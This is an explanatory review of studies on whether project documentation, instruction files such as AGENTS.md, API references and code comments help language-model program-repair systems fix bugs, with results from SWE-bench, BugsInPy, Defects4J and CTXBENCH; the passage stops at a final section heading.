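# Giving code-repair models access to project documentation, API specifications and comments

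## What code repair needs to know about intended behaviour

Automated program repair systems generate a code change, called a *patch*, to fix a fault in a program. Early systems searched through many variants of the program, or filled in templates drawn from past fixes, until the tests passed. Since about 2022, researchers have increasingly given the faulty code to a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and source code, to write the patch.

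Any repair system needs a description of what the program should do. This usually comes from a bug report and the project's tests, which both leave out a lot. Most projects have other text about intended behaviour, such as code comments, reference manuals, interface descriptions and rules for contributors. Researchers have begun to give this text to repair models, partly to increase the number of correct fixes and partly so that the models break fewer of the project's rules.

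### The repair loop

Most repair systems follow some version of the loop that a programmer follows when debugging.

1. Someone reports a fault. The report may be a complaint in plain language ("names come out in the wrong order") or a failing test, which is a short program that runs the code on a fixed input and compares the result with an expected one.
2. The system locates the fault, narrowing the project down to the files and lines that probably cause it.
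3. The model proposes a patch.
4. The system applies the patch, compiles the code and runs the tests. These include the test that failed and the regression tests, which passed before the change and should still pass after it.
5. If a test fails, the system sends the error output back to the model, and the model tries again until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

ChatRepair (2024) runs a nearly minimal version of this loop. It gives GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 the buggy lines and the exact message from the failed check, runs the full test suite on the proposed fix, and returns any new failures to the model. This takes about 22 rounds on average. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatRepair fixed 162 of 337 real Java bugs, at about $0.42 a bug.

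Code-repair systems differ in how much the model controls the next step. With a one-shot prompt, the model receives one query and returns one patch, and any searching or testing happens outside the model. ChatRepair gives the model many turns, but in an order that a programmer fixed in advance. A coding agent such as RepairAgent chooses each step itself, using tools to read files, compile, run tests and edit until the tests pass or progress stalls.

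A model given a one-shot prompt cannot consult a relevant manual page that the prompt leaves out. An agent can open the page itself, but only if it searches for it, and every page it opens uses more tokens.

### Why the code cannot settle what counts as a bug

*On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi, 2026) uses one line of Python, `return sorted(list)`, to show that the same code can be correct or buggy depending on its intended behaviour. The line is correct in a method meant to sort capital and small letters differently, but it is a bug in a method meant to ignore case.

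Both methods return A, C, b for `["b", "A", "C"]`, because Python compares strings by the numeric codes of their characters, and every English capital has a smaller code than every lowercase letter. The first author intended this order, but the second expected A, b, C, so the second method has a bug. Changing it to `sorted(list, key=str.lower)` fixes the bug by making Python compare lowercase versions of the strings. The same change would introduce a bug in the first method.

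Even a better model cannot tell from the line alone what the code was meant to do. Real code usually gives more hints, such as method names and calling code, and a model trained on millions of programs guesses well from them. But guesses based on convention go wrong where a project's intended behaviour is unconventional.

A test can supply the missing fact only if the two versions of the method return different results for its input. Both return a, b, c for `["b", "a", "c"]`, so a test with that list passes with either version.

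### Plausible and correct patches

Repair researchers distinguish between plausible and correct patches. *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (2025) defines a patch as *plausible* if it compiles and passes all the available tests, including the one that first failed. A patch is *correct* if it implements the intended behaviour. Plausibility depends on which tests are used. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a patch can be plausible under a benchmark's tests but fail a broader set from the same project.

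Vitale and colleagues give the example of a method that computes the mean of a column in a spreadsheet file. The method should count empty cells as 0, but it crashes on them. A model without documentation might make the method skip empty cells, which would stop the crash and pass a test that only checks for crashes. But for a column holding 4, an empty cell and 8, the method would then return 6 instead of 4.

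Evidence on how often this happens comes mostly from collections of past bugs. Defects4J has 854 bugs from 17 Java projects, each with a test that exposes the bug and the developers' fix, with unrelated changes removed. An older release used in some papers has 835. *BugsInPy* (Widyasari, Sim and colleagues, 2020) is a Python counterpart with 493 bugs, also from 17 projects.

*SWE-bench* (2023) is closer to everyday maintenance. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, each of which gives the model a whole repository and the text of a GitHub issue, or problem report. The best model of 2023 solved 1.96% of them. Many later studies use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for OpenAI. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports a 94.4% success rate for an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash on tasks built from that subset.

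A patch for a SWE-bench Verified task counts as successful if it passes the tests. One task, from the web framework Django, involves passing a database password to another program through an environment variable. Python's `subprocess.run` accepts only strings as environment variable values, so the developers' fix converts the password with `str()`. The original test uses only the string "secret" as a password. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found 25 patches that pass this test without the conversion but fail when the password is stored as a number. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a similar gap in the tests for another Django task, where a patch repairs the function `escape()` but omits a change needed in the downstream function `urlize()`, which no test covers.

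Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches from leading agents that had previously passed, or about one in five. That figure depends on the new tests being fair. Wu and colleagues note that the SWE-ABS team first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 tasks because those tests were tied to details of the developers' own fix.

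An earlier audit, PatchDiff, shows why the true error rate is hard to determine. Its researchers took 877 plausible patches and found inputs on which 260 of them behaved differently from the developers' fix. They examined 77 of those by hand and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Finding a difference in behaviour is fairly easy to automate, but deciding which behaviour the project wanted requires a written specification or a maintainer to ask.

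Generating more tests automatically does not solve this problem. SWE-bench hides its tests from the model, so many systems generate their own from the issue text, and a generated test can repeat the misreading that produced the patch. In an experiment on 449 tasks described by Wu and colleagues, 50 of 229 first patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the generated tests but failed the hidden ones. After the model revised its patches against the generated tests, the count was 64 of 251. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025) describes a project that assumed failing tests would carry enough information about intended behaviour. The project then found cases where they did not, such as a wrong patch that passed because every test checked only for a null value.

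Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 Verified tasks that one of the company's models had failed to solve reliably. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three issues but the description covers only one. These tasks were unusually hard, so the share of flawed tasks among all 500 is probably lower. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores because of these flaws and because models had seen some of the solutions in training.

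Checking whether a patch is correct usually means comparing it with the developers' fix, which requires judgement. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed textually from the developers' fixes, so exact matching is too strict. Human reviewers sometimes disagree. When 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers assessing each patch, all five agreed on 118.

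### The text a project holds

Much of the intended behaviour that the tests leave out is written down elsewhere. The table lists the main kinds of text that describe it. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions or web addresses that one piece of software offers to others.

| Kind of text | Short example | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Above a method in an Android app: it empties a queue and "notifies the dataset change to the nearby devices" | The developers who edit that code |
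| API reference | Python's entry for `sorted`: the function compares elements directly unless the caller supplies a `key` | The developers of the library, often outside the project |
| Machine-readable API specification | A file in the OpenAPI format in which the parameter `limit` is a whole number no greater than 100 | The team that runs the service |
| Protocol standard | HTTP: a server that refuses a request with code 405 must list the permitted methods in an `Allow` header | A standards body, in this case the Internet Engineering Task Force |
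| Coding guideline | SymPy, a mathematics library: the first line of a commit message has at most 71 characters | The project's maintainers |
| Instruction file | A line in `AGENTS.md`, which a coding agent loads at the start of a session: "Run the full test suite before you commit" | The developers who use agents on the project |

Vitale and colleagues describe an Android method that emptied a queue but never sent the notification its comment called for. They argue that neither a person nor a model could have found the fault without the comment. That is a little strong, since Android programmers know that a list on screen usually needs such a call after its data changes, but the comment confirms that this method requires one.

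The last column of the table helps determine how far a repair system should trust each text. A developer can change a method and forget to update the comment above it. A protocol standard rarely changes, and the project can't change it. An API reference may describe a newer version of a library than the one the project has installed. A single text also seldom contains all the evidence about a bug. *BRIEF* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence scattered across documentation, tests and code.

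### Two outcomes to measure

Better access to this text could improve a repair system in two ways, and they need separate measurements.

To test whether documentation helps a system fix more bugs correctly, researchers count the bugs it patches correctly with and without the documentation. Many papers instead count plausible patches, which pass the tests but may still be wrong, because running tests is faster than reading patches. A gain in plausible patches is weaker evidence that documentation helps.

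The second is fewer *specification violations*. A specification, in the broad sense, is any statement of what code must do, from a comment to an OpenAPI file. A violation is behaviour, code or a step in the development process that breaks such a statement, even if every test passes. Violations are counted per requirement, and only for requirements that apply to the task. For example, SymPy's limit on the length of a commit message's first line applies when an agent makes a commit. A 41-character line is within that limit, but a 93-character line violates it.

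Some faults show up in both measurements. The Django patches without `str()` are incorrect, and they also break a requirement of the interface they call. Often, though, a fault shows up in only one. An agent could repair the case-insensitive sort correctly but describe it in a commit line that is too long at 93 characters, or write an acceptable commit message for a sort that is still wrong. Dang and colleagues found agents that resolved most of their tasks but still broke 43.1% of the project rules that applied. A style guide would do little to help an agent fix the sort order, and a comment about sort order would not shorten a commit message, so the effect of adding documentation depends on which document is added and which outcome is measured.

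## How documents reach the model

A model's context, the text it receives before it starts to write, has a size limit, and some manuals exceed it. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) describes a manual for simulation software that runs to 241,283 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, while many models accept at most 128,000. Even when a manual fits, nearly all of it is irrelevant to any one bug, so a person or a program has to select the useful part.

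Repair systems use three routes, which differ mainly in who does the picking.

| Route | Who or what picks the text | When the text arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A search program that ranks passages by similarity to the bug | Before the model writes a patch | The ranking can miss the passage that matters |
| Loaded file | The developers who wrote the file | At the start of every session | The developers wrote it without knowing about the bug |
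| Search by the agent | The model itself | While the model works | The model may never look |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) lists several points at which retrieval can fail to help. The relevant text may not exist, the search may miss it, it may be poorly placed in the prompt, it may lack the detail needed to answer the question, or the model may not use it. Most experiments record only whether the final patch passed, which makes these failures hard to tell apart.

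### Retrieval by similarity

*Hierarchical Knowledge Injection for Improving LLM-based Program Repair* (Ehsani, Parra and colleagues, 2025) presents a retrieval system for Python projects that handles documentation in five steps.

1. A script cuts the project's official documentation into chunks of equal size.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
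3. The same model turns the faulty function into a vector. The whole body of the function serves as the search query, including its calls to other code.
4. The system ranks the chunks by how similar their vectors are to the query's vector.
5. A language model answers four questions from the best-ranked chunks, and the answers go into the repair prompt.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

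cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the query's vector and d is a chunk's vector. The numerator is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The denominator is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A result of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the query's vector is (3, 4), a chunk at (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 and a chunk at (4, −3) scores (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0, so the system ranks the first chunk higher. Doubling the first chunk's vector to (8, 6) still gives 0.96, because the formula divides by the vectors' lengths.

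Because the vectors capture meaning, a query about emptying a queue can find a passage about clearing pending items, even if they share no words. But a passage can resemble the faulty code without helping to fix it. The line `return sorted(list)` doesn't mention capital letters or the `key` argument, so general passages about sorting may rank above the one that explains how to ignore case. Splitting documents into equal-sized chunks can also separate a rule from its exception.

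The four questions in the last step narrow the retrieved text to what a repair needs. They ask for:

- the correct behaviour of the faulty function;
- the intended use of the function and of the APIs it calls;
- the constraints and edge cases of those APIs;
- any limitations, warnings or recommended practices.

The repair model therefore sees another model's short answers, and a mistake in an answer goes into the prompt along with everything else. (Whether models do better with raw evidence or with a structured plan is a separate question.)

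### Results on 314 Python bugs

Ehsani and colleagues tested the system on 314 bugs from BugsInPy, each of which the developers had fixed by changing a single function. The researchers told the models which function and added information in three layers. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini each made ten attempts at every bug with the first layer. Only the bugs that a model failed to fix went on to the next layer, for ten more attempts.

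| Layer | What it adds to the prompt | Fixed by Llama 3.3 | Fixed by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | The faulty function, failing tests, error messages, values of variables and the GitHub report | 207 | 197 |
| Repository | Files that often change together with the faulty one, definitions of the code that the function uses, and the latest change to the function | 235 | 221 |
| Project | Answers drawn from the documentation and from past issues | 250 | 229 |

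The last figure for GPT-4o-mini is probably one too high. The paper's table implies 8 new fixes in the project layer, but its text gives 7, and its counts by bug type add up to 228.

A bug counted as fixed if at least one attempt passed all the tests. The researchers then checked the passing patches by hand, so the table counts only correct ones.

Ehsani and colleagues' main example of documentation helping a model fix a bug comes from the video downloader youtube-dl. A regular expression (a pattern for matching text) mishandled whole numbers that begin with zero. Such numbers are ambiguous because `010` is ten in decimal but eight in octal (base 8). The answers drawn from the documentation specified that the function had to accept decimal numbers, hexadecimal numbers starting with `0x`, and octal numbers starting with `0`. With that sentence in the prompt, the model produced a correct patch.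 Ehsani and colleagues write only that the sentence "likely" made the difference, which is fair, since they did not try the same prompt without it.

### Extra documentation or extra attempts?

For two reasons, the experiment can't show that documentation fixed 15 more bugs for Llama 3.3, although the table is easy to read that way.

The project layer adds documentation and past issues together, and Ehsani and colleagues never test either one alone. They discuss three fixes from this layer in detail, crediting the youtube-dl fix to documentation and the other two to past issues. In one of those two, from the web-scraping library scrapy, a request for a site's `robots.txt` file caused a `KeyError`, and an earlier issue had recommended handling that kind of missing entry.

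The other reason is that each new layer came with ten new attempts. Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so repeating the prompt can be enough to fix a bug. If a bug has a 5% chance of a correct fix on each attempt, the chance of at least one fix in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Such bugs would also be common among those still unsolved, because each has a 36% chance of remaining unfixed after the first 20 attempts. Llama 3.3 had 79 unsolved bugs when it reached the project layer. With an average chance of 2% per attempt, ten more attempts with the old prompt would have fixed about 15 of them.

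A simple control would be to let the model attempt the 79 bugs ten more times with the repository-layer prompt unchanged. Ehsani and colleagues report no such run. When they discuss threats to their conclusions, they attribute any fix that appears in a new layer to the information that layer added.

The bug-layer results give a rough estimate of what repetition achieves. The prompt stayed the same in that layer, and Llama 3.3 fixed about 61% of the bugs within five attempts and 66% within ten. The five extra attempts therefore fixed about 15 more bugs with no new information, the same number as the whole project layer. Repetition yields less as the easier bugs drop out, so the next ten attempts would probably not have done as well, but they would have fixed some.

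The success rate on a single attempt supports the same conclusion. For Llama 3.3, it stayed at 50%, to the nearest percentage point, when the project layer was added. For the average to change so little, attempts on the 15 newly fixed bugs must have succeeded no more than about two times in ten. Chance would produce that pattern, but so would a weak but real benefit from the documentation.

The 28 fixes from the repository layer are easier to believe, because some of them show which fact the model was missing. One bug in luigi, a tool for running chains of data-processing jobs, required switching off an option in a call to the class `CentralPlannerScheduler`. Llama 3.3 invented a variable, `self._config`, when the prompt left out the class's definition, but set the right option when the definition was included.

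The study's design may understate how useful documentation is. The bug layer includes the values that variables should have had when the failing test ran, which the researchers took from the corrected program. Those values already reveal part of the intended behaviour. Someone repairing a new bug would not have them, so documentation might help more.

### Choosing the search query

Retrieval also depends on the query, and a faulty function can make a poor query. *RELREPAIR* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 255 Java bugs from Defects4J. Its system retrieves the project's code and comments instead of manual pages, but uses the same embedding method.

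In one stage, GPT-3.5 generates two possible causes of the bug and five names of functions that might fix it. The system then searches for function signatures (names with their parameters) and comments similar to that output. This stage fixed 15 bugs, compared with 4 when the system searched with the faulty function. A later stage retrieves whole code snippets. Matching the function's comments and code separately in this stage raised the number of fixes from 16 to 39.

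One of those bugs, in the charting library JFreeChart, let quotation marks in a tooltip break a web page. The search found a neighbouring function that passed its text through the project's `htmlEscape` method. The model copied the call, and the page displayed correctly.

*RELREPAIR* also gives the model more attempts with retrieval than without. The model gets one attempt without retrieval, 20 with signatures and up to 300 with snippets, so the rise from 47 fixed bugs to 101 overstates the value of the retrieved text. The comparison of queries is fairer because both versions include the retrieval stages.

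The bug report can also serve as the query. In *RepoRepair* (2026), a language model writes a short description of every file and function, and the system then looks for the descriptions that best match the report. This helps to locate the fault, but it can't show what the developers intended, because the model bases its descriptions on the existing code. It would accurately describe the faulty `sorted(list)` as a function that sorts a list, without indicating what the code should do instead.

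### Files loaded in every session

Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` avoid the search problem because the agent loads them regardless of the task. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven systems, Mistral Vibe puts the top-level `AGENTS.md` into the prompt and adds one from a subfolder when the agent reads a file in that subfolder. Gemini CLI merges files from three levels. A census of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories, cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), found agent instructions in 26.3% of them.

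Developers mostly use instruction files for build commands, test instructions, conventions and an overview of the code. They write these files before anyone has reported the bug, so the files are unlikely to mention the disputed behaviour. An outdated file is worse because it misleads the agent in every session.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran the largest experiment described here on whether instruction files help. They needed projects whose developers had written such files, and the repositories in SWE-bench had none. So they built CTXBENCH, a set of 138 bug fixes and new features from 12 less well-known Python repositories. Each agent tried every task once with no file, once with a file a model had generated from the repository, and once with the developers' file. The table gives the share of tasks in which the patch passed all the tests.

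| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised the average by 2.4 points. A difference at least that large would occur about 21% of the time if the files had no effect, so it is not statistically significant. The generated files lowered the average by about 2 points, which is not significant either. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, generated files made almost no difference.

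The developers' files did beat the generated ones by about 4 points, and that gap is significant. (Gloaguen and colleagues give it as 7%, measured relative to the lower rate.)

Both kinds of file made the agents more expensive to run. Generated files added 20% to the average cost on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH. The developers' files added about 19% on average, ranging from 6% for GPT-5.1 mini to 42% for GPT-5.2.

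The files affected what the agents did. Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. The code overviews did not help them reach the right files sooner.

Part of the explanation is that the files repeat what agents can find elsewhere. Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the other documentation from the CTXBENCH repositories, including every Markdown file, the example code and the `docs` folder. The generated files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A generated file might therefore help in a project with almost no documentation.

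### Precise task descriptions

The design of CTXBENCH may hide some of the benefit of documents. Many of the original issues were too vague to test, and some pull requests (proposed code changes) had no description. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore had a language model write a new description for each task, using both the original discussion and the developers' fix. They instructed it to include the expected behaviour and, for new features, also the valid inputs, edge cases, error handling and exact wording of any message.

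If a task description already specifies details a developer might otherwise look up in a manual, such as what happens with an empty input, an instruction file that covers the same details adds nothing. The CTXBENCH result therefore applies to well-specified tasks, and most bug reports are not well specified.

The researchers also rewrote the SWE-bench descriptions in the same way, to check the quality of their method. With the rewritten descriptions and no instruction file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's rose from 30.3% to 46.9%. These gains are several times larger than the average effect of any instruction file in the study, which suggests that text about intended behaviour can help a lot when it concerns the task.

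They are probably also larger than a real project could expect, because the model that wrote the descriptions was given the fix. Gloaguen and colleagues read all the CTXBENCH descriptions and found that none gave the solution away, but access to the fix could still have helped the model choose which edge cases to mention.

With the original SWE-bench descriptions, generated files lowered GPT-5.2's success rate by 2 points and raised Qwen3-30B-Coder's by 2, so vague descriptions did not make generated files useful. This is unsurprising because a file generated from a repository can only repeat what the repository already contains. It would be more interesting to pair a vague report with a file written by people who know what the software should do, but Gloaguen and colleagues did not test this.

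### Whole files and selected parts

Loading an entire file into the prompt might be the wrong way to deliver documentation. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared three conditions: no file, the whole `AGENTS.md` in the prompt, and topic pages the agent could open on demand. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, all from three Python repositories, with three runs per task in each condition.

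| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 24 of 45 runs passed | 30 of 51 runs passed |
| Whole file | 25 of 45 | 29 of 51 |
| Topic pages | 25 of 45 | 27 of 51 |

None of these differences is significant, but the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Khatri calculates that it had a 43% chance of missing a true improvement of 30 percentage points. Reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

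In one repository, the topic pages had the same content as the whole `AGENTS.md` file, but in the other two they were a generated guide with about 10 and 18 times as many words. Because of this difference, which Khatri acknowledges, the experiment can't separate the effect of selecting text from the effect of having more text to select from.

Khatri examined the runs that came closest to passing and concluded that the agents lacked implementation skill, not information. That conclusion is too strong, because the instruction files in these runs lacked sentences the agents needed. In one task, for a library that connects programs to Google's Firebase service, the software had to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri treats this as a poor design choice, though one sentence in a specification would have settled it. In another task,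 Khatri describes the gap as one of "exact behavioral specification", which a good document supplies. Khatri leaves open whether a document written for the task would help.

### Time and cost

Studies have found conflicting effects of documentation files on run time and token use. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, ran Codex on 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' `AGENTS.md`. With the file, the median run time fell 29%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median number of output tokens fell 17%.

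Most of the tokens in an agent's session are ones it reads, so the 17% saving does not apply to total use. The median total of tokens read and written rose by 1.3%. The mean fell by about 10%, so the overall saving came mostly from a few very long runs.

Lulla and colleagues did not measure whether the patches were correct. They looked at 50 results to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but an agent that finishes sooner may have checked less. The tasks were also small, with at most 100 changed lines in at most five files.

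Khatri suggests that Lulla and colleagues disagree with Gloaguen and colleagues because Lulla's group used Codex and Gloaguen's used Claude. This can't be right, because two of the four configurations Gloaguen's group tested used Codex. The disagreement more likely comes from differences in the tasks and in the files' instructions to agents.

There is some evidence that the testing instructions in these files affect cost and running time. Gloaguen and colleagues removed those instructions from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. The average cost on CTXBENCH fell from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, with no significant change in success. In Khatri's experiment, the file for opshin, a compiler, included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per session without the file and 2.4 times with it, and its average time fell from 2,689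 to 2,066 seconds. That result rests on only a handful of tasks, and Khatri calls it exploratory, but it is plausible that a warning about slow tests would save time.

Instruction files may be most useful for preventing rule violations, which none of the three experiments counted. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers limit these files to requirements that an agent would not find in the README, such as unusual conventions.

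### Search by the agent

A coding agent can also look for documents itself, usually by searching for a word and opening the files that contain it. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of 13 coding agents and identifies only one, Moatless Tools, that gives the model an embedding search tool. The others use methods such as keyword search and maps of the code's structure.

*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) describes the trade-off between using an embedding index and searching live files. An embedding index is a copy of the text, so it becomes outdated when the text changes. It also handles exact names poorly: an agent looking for the class that `Parser` extends may get similar classes instead. Searching the live files gives current text and exact matches, but the agent has to read through a lot of raw output, which takes time and fills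 the context with irrelevant material.

Well-designed search tools can reduce the number of tokens that documentation takes up. The system in *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* gives an agent one command to search the manual by keyword and another to open the entry it finds. One lookup used 3,381 tokens, or 1.4% of the manual. Browsing the manual level by level, without a keyword, used 1.8%. Neither method needs embeddings. But keyword search requires the agent to guess a word that the manual uses, so it can fail where a search by meaning would succeed.

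The agent also has to decide to look for documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) studied 557 real coding sessions, which covered all kinds of programming work, including repair. In 43% of the sessions, the researchers did not observe the agent interacting with any documents. In the rest, agents searched for or read documents 1,615 times in total.

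| Type of document | Share of searches and reads |
|---|---|
| Instruction files for agents | 33.7% |
| Agents' own working notes, such as plans | 23.7% |
| Configuration files | 12.1% |
| Task descriptions and requirements | 8.0% |
| READMEs | 5.5% |
| Architecture documents | 4.3% |
| API references | 2.3% |
| All other types | 10.5% |

More than half of this reading was of text written by or for agents. Working notes are a weak source for repair, because an agent that misunderstands the intended behaviour will write the misunderstanding into its plan and may read it again later. API references, which are much more likely to contain an independent statement of what a call should do, came up only 37 times.

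The true figure for API references is higher because Gao and Chen could observe only files in the repository, so they missed reference pages on websites and Python docstrings. They also missed instruction files that load automatically, unless the agent opened them again. A language model sorted the documents with unclear names into types, and nobody has checked its labels by hand. The sessions came from developers who chose to share them, mostly users of Claude Code.

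An agent's response to failure matters most for repair. Gao and Chen identified 2,034 failures, such as a failed test, a failed build or a tool error. The agent's first response was to read code in 31% of them and to retry the same action in 20%. It turned to documentation in 5.4%. The researchers found no case in which an agent ran a test or a build immediately after reading a document. Agents may still have compared their code with a document in their reasoning, which the logs don't record.

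Reading code first is often sensible, since many errors are simple slips. It helps less when the code runs but does the wrong thing, because the agent then needs a description of the right behaviour. An agent that never looks for documentation may also miss a coding guideline that applies to its change. It is still unknown whether agents would fix more bugs if they consulted documentation after a failure. Gao and Chen could determine the outcome of only 11 failures after which agents did so. The agents resolved 7 of the 11, but the sample is too small to compare with other responses to failure.

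## Code comments as repair evidence

A code comment needs no separate search, because a model that reads a method usually reads the comment above it too. But researchers often remove comments from repair models' training data, a practice that began with older neural networks, which handled such text poorly. Vitale and colleagues tested whether comments help newer models fix bugs.

In the earlier Android example, the faulty method sorts a queue, passes each item to `mNearbyDeviceAdapter` and then clears the queue. The developers' fix adds one line at the end, `mNearbyDeviceAdapter.notifyDataSetChanged()`. A model that compares the comment with the code can work out that this step is missing.

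### Five kinds of comment

Vitale and colleagues sort comments into five kinds by what they describe. The table applies them to the spreadsheet method described earlier, which crashes on empty cells. For the column containing 4, an empty cell and 8, the correct result is 4, but a patch that skips the empty cell returns 6.

| Kind | What it describes | Example for this method | Results it allows |
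|---|---|---|---|
| What | The method's function | Computes a column's mean, with empty cells as 0 | 4 |
| How | The steps in the code | Adds up the column and divides by the number of rows | 4 |
| Why | The reason the method exists | Provides a robust mean for statistics | 4 or 6 |
| Usage | How to call the method | Use only on columns of numbers and empty cells | 4 or 6 |
| Property | What holds before or after the call | Returns a number | 4 or 6 |

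The usage and property comments both show that the method should not crash, but neither rules out skipping the cell. The "how" comment rules it out only indirectly, because dividing by the number of rows means dividing by three. The detail in a comment therefore matters at least as much as its kind. A property comment that gave the result for an empty cell would make clear whether to skip it, and a program could also turn that comment into an automatic check.

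Developers often mix different kinds of content in a single comment. Vitale and colleagues cite a study in which more than 66% of the comments in popular Java repositories covered more than one kind.

### Training and testing with comments

The experiment used 116,372 pairs of Java methods, each consisting of a faulty version and the developers' fix. They came from GitHub commits between 2011 and 2017. The researchers kept only commits that changed a single method, because the models would receive one method at a time.

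Fewer than 20% of the methods had comments, and many of those were poor. One method, `format`, had the comment "Formatting". The researchers therefore removed all the developers' comments and had GPT-3.5 write new ones, one sentence of each kind per method. In a sample of 400, they judged that 93% of the comments matched their intended kind, and the median accuracy score was 4 out of 5.

They then fine-tuned two small models, meaning they trained existing models further on this task. CodeT5+ has 220 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and DeepSeek-Coder has 1.3 billion. They trained one copy of each model on methods with comments and another on the same methods without them. Each copy then tried to fix 11,637 new bugs, once with comments and once without. The table gives the share of attempts that exactly matched the developers' fix.

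| Model | Comments in training | Tested without comments | Tested with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | No | 3.26% | 3.73% |
| CodeT5+ | Yes | 2.78% | 9.80% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | No | 5.57% | 7.90% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Yes | 5.09% | 12.77% |

With comments in both training and testing, CodeT5+ matched three times as many fixes as it did with comments in neither, and DeepSeek-Coder matched 2.3 times as many. Training with comments lowered each model's score by about half a percentage point when the test methods had none. GPT-4.1, a larger model that the researchers did not fine-tune, improved from 6.11% to 8.63% when the test methods had comments.

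The percentages are low partly because exact matching is a strict measure, which rejects correct patches that are worded differently.

One of the bugs that only the comment-trained CodeT5+ fixed was in a method that created a buffer but never stored it. According to the property comment, the method "ensures that an aggregation buffer is available" for a given key, and the model added the missing step. In another case, an accurate comment seems to have led the model to a wrong fix. The developers' fix stopped a method from storing an answer's ID in an event, but the model's fix stored the whole answer there instead. The "how" comment included a phrase about exceptions "to set in the event". When the researchers deleted that phrase, the model produced the correct fix.

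### Which kinds mattered most

Vitale and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each piece of the input contributed to the output. "How" comments mattered most for both models. "What" comments mattered least for CodeT5+, while usage and property comments mattered least for DeepSeek-Coder.

SHAP gives only estimates, so the researchers also trained and tested CodeT5+ again without the "how" comments. Its accuracy was 91% higher than with no comments, which works out to an accuracy of about 6.2%. The other four kinds of comment together therefore kept a little under half of the original gain.

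### Comments that contain the answer

GPT-3.5 wrote all these comments from the *fixed* version of each method. Vitale and colleagues did this to imitate a project whose developers document their methods properly, and they acknowledge that nobody could do it for a new bug. But using the fixed code makes the results hard to interpret, because a description of it can reveal the fix.

"How" comments, which were the most helpful kind, are also the most likely to contain the fix, because they list the steps of the corrected method. If the fix adds a call, a good summary of the steps may mention it. The strict measure could add to the problem, since a comment that echoes the developers' code may help a model match their wording on a bug it would have fixed anyway.

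The researchers also tested the models with comments that GPT-3.5 wrote from the faulty methods. The copy of CodeT5+ trained with comments matched 2.67% of the fixes when given these comments, 2.78% when given none, and 9.80% when given comments from the fixed code. The copy trained without comments fell from 3.26% to 2.92%. Results for DeepSeek-Coder were similar.

Both tests used the same five kinds of comment, so almost all of the gain must have come from information that was in the fixed code but not in the faulty code. Some of that information would be the intended behaviour, which a careful developer could have written down before the bug appeared, and the rest would be details of the solution. The experiment can't show how much there was of each.

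Vitale and colleagues conclude that comments from faulty code don't help and can mislead. The first claim is well supported, while the second is plausible but thinly supported, because the two drops amount to about 40 and 13 bugs out of 11,637.

The best test would use comments that developers wrote before anyone fixed the bug. The researchers decided against this because it would have left a small and uneven dataset. But even if only 15% of the test methods had such comments, the dataset would include about 1,700 bugs, more than most repair studies use.

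### What this means for real repositories

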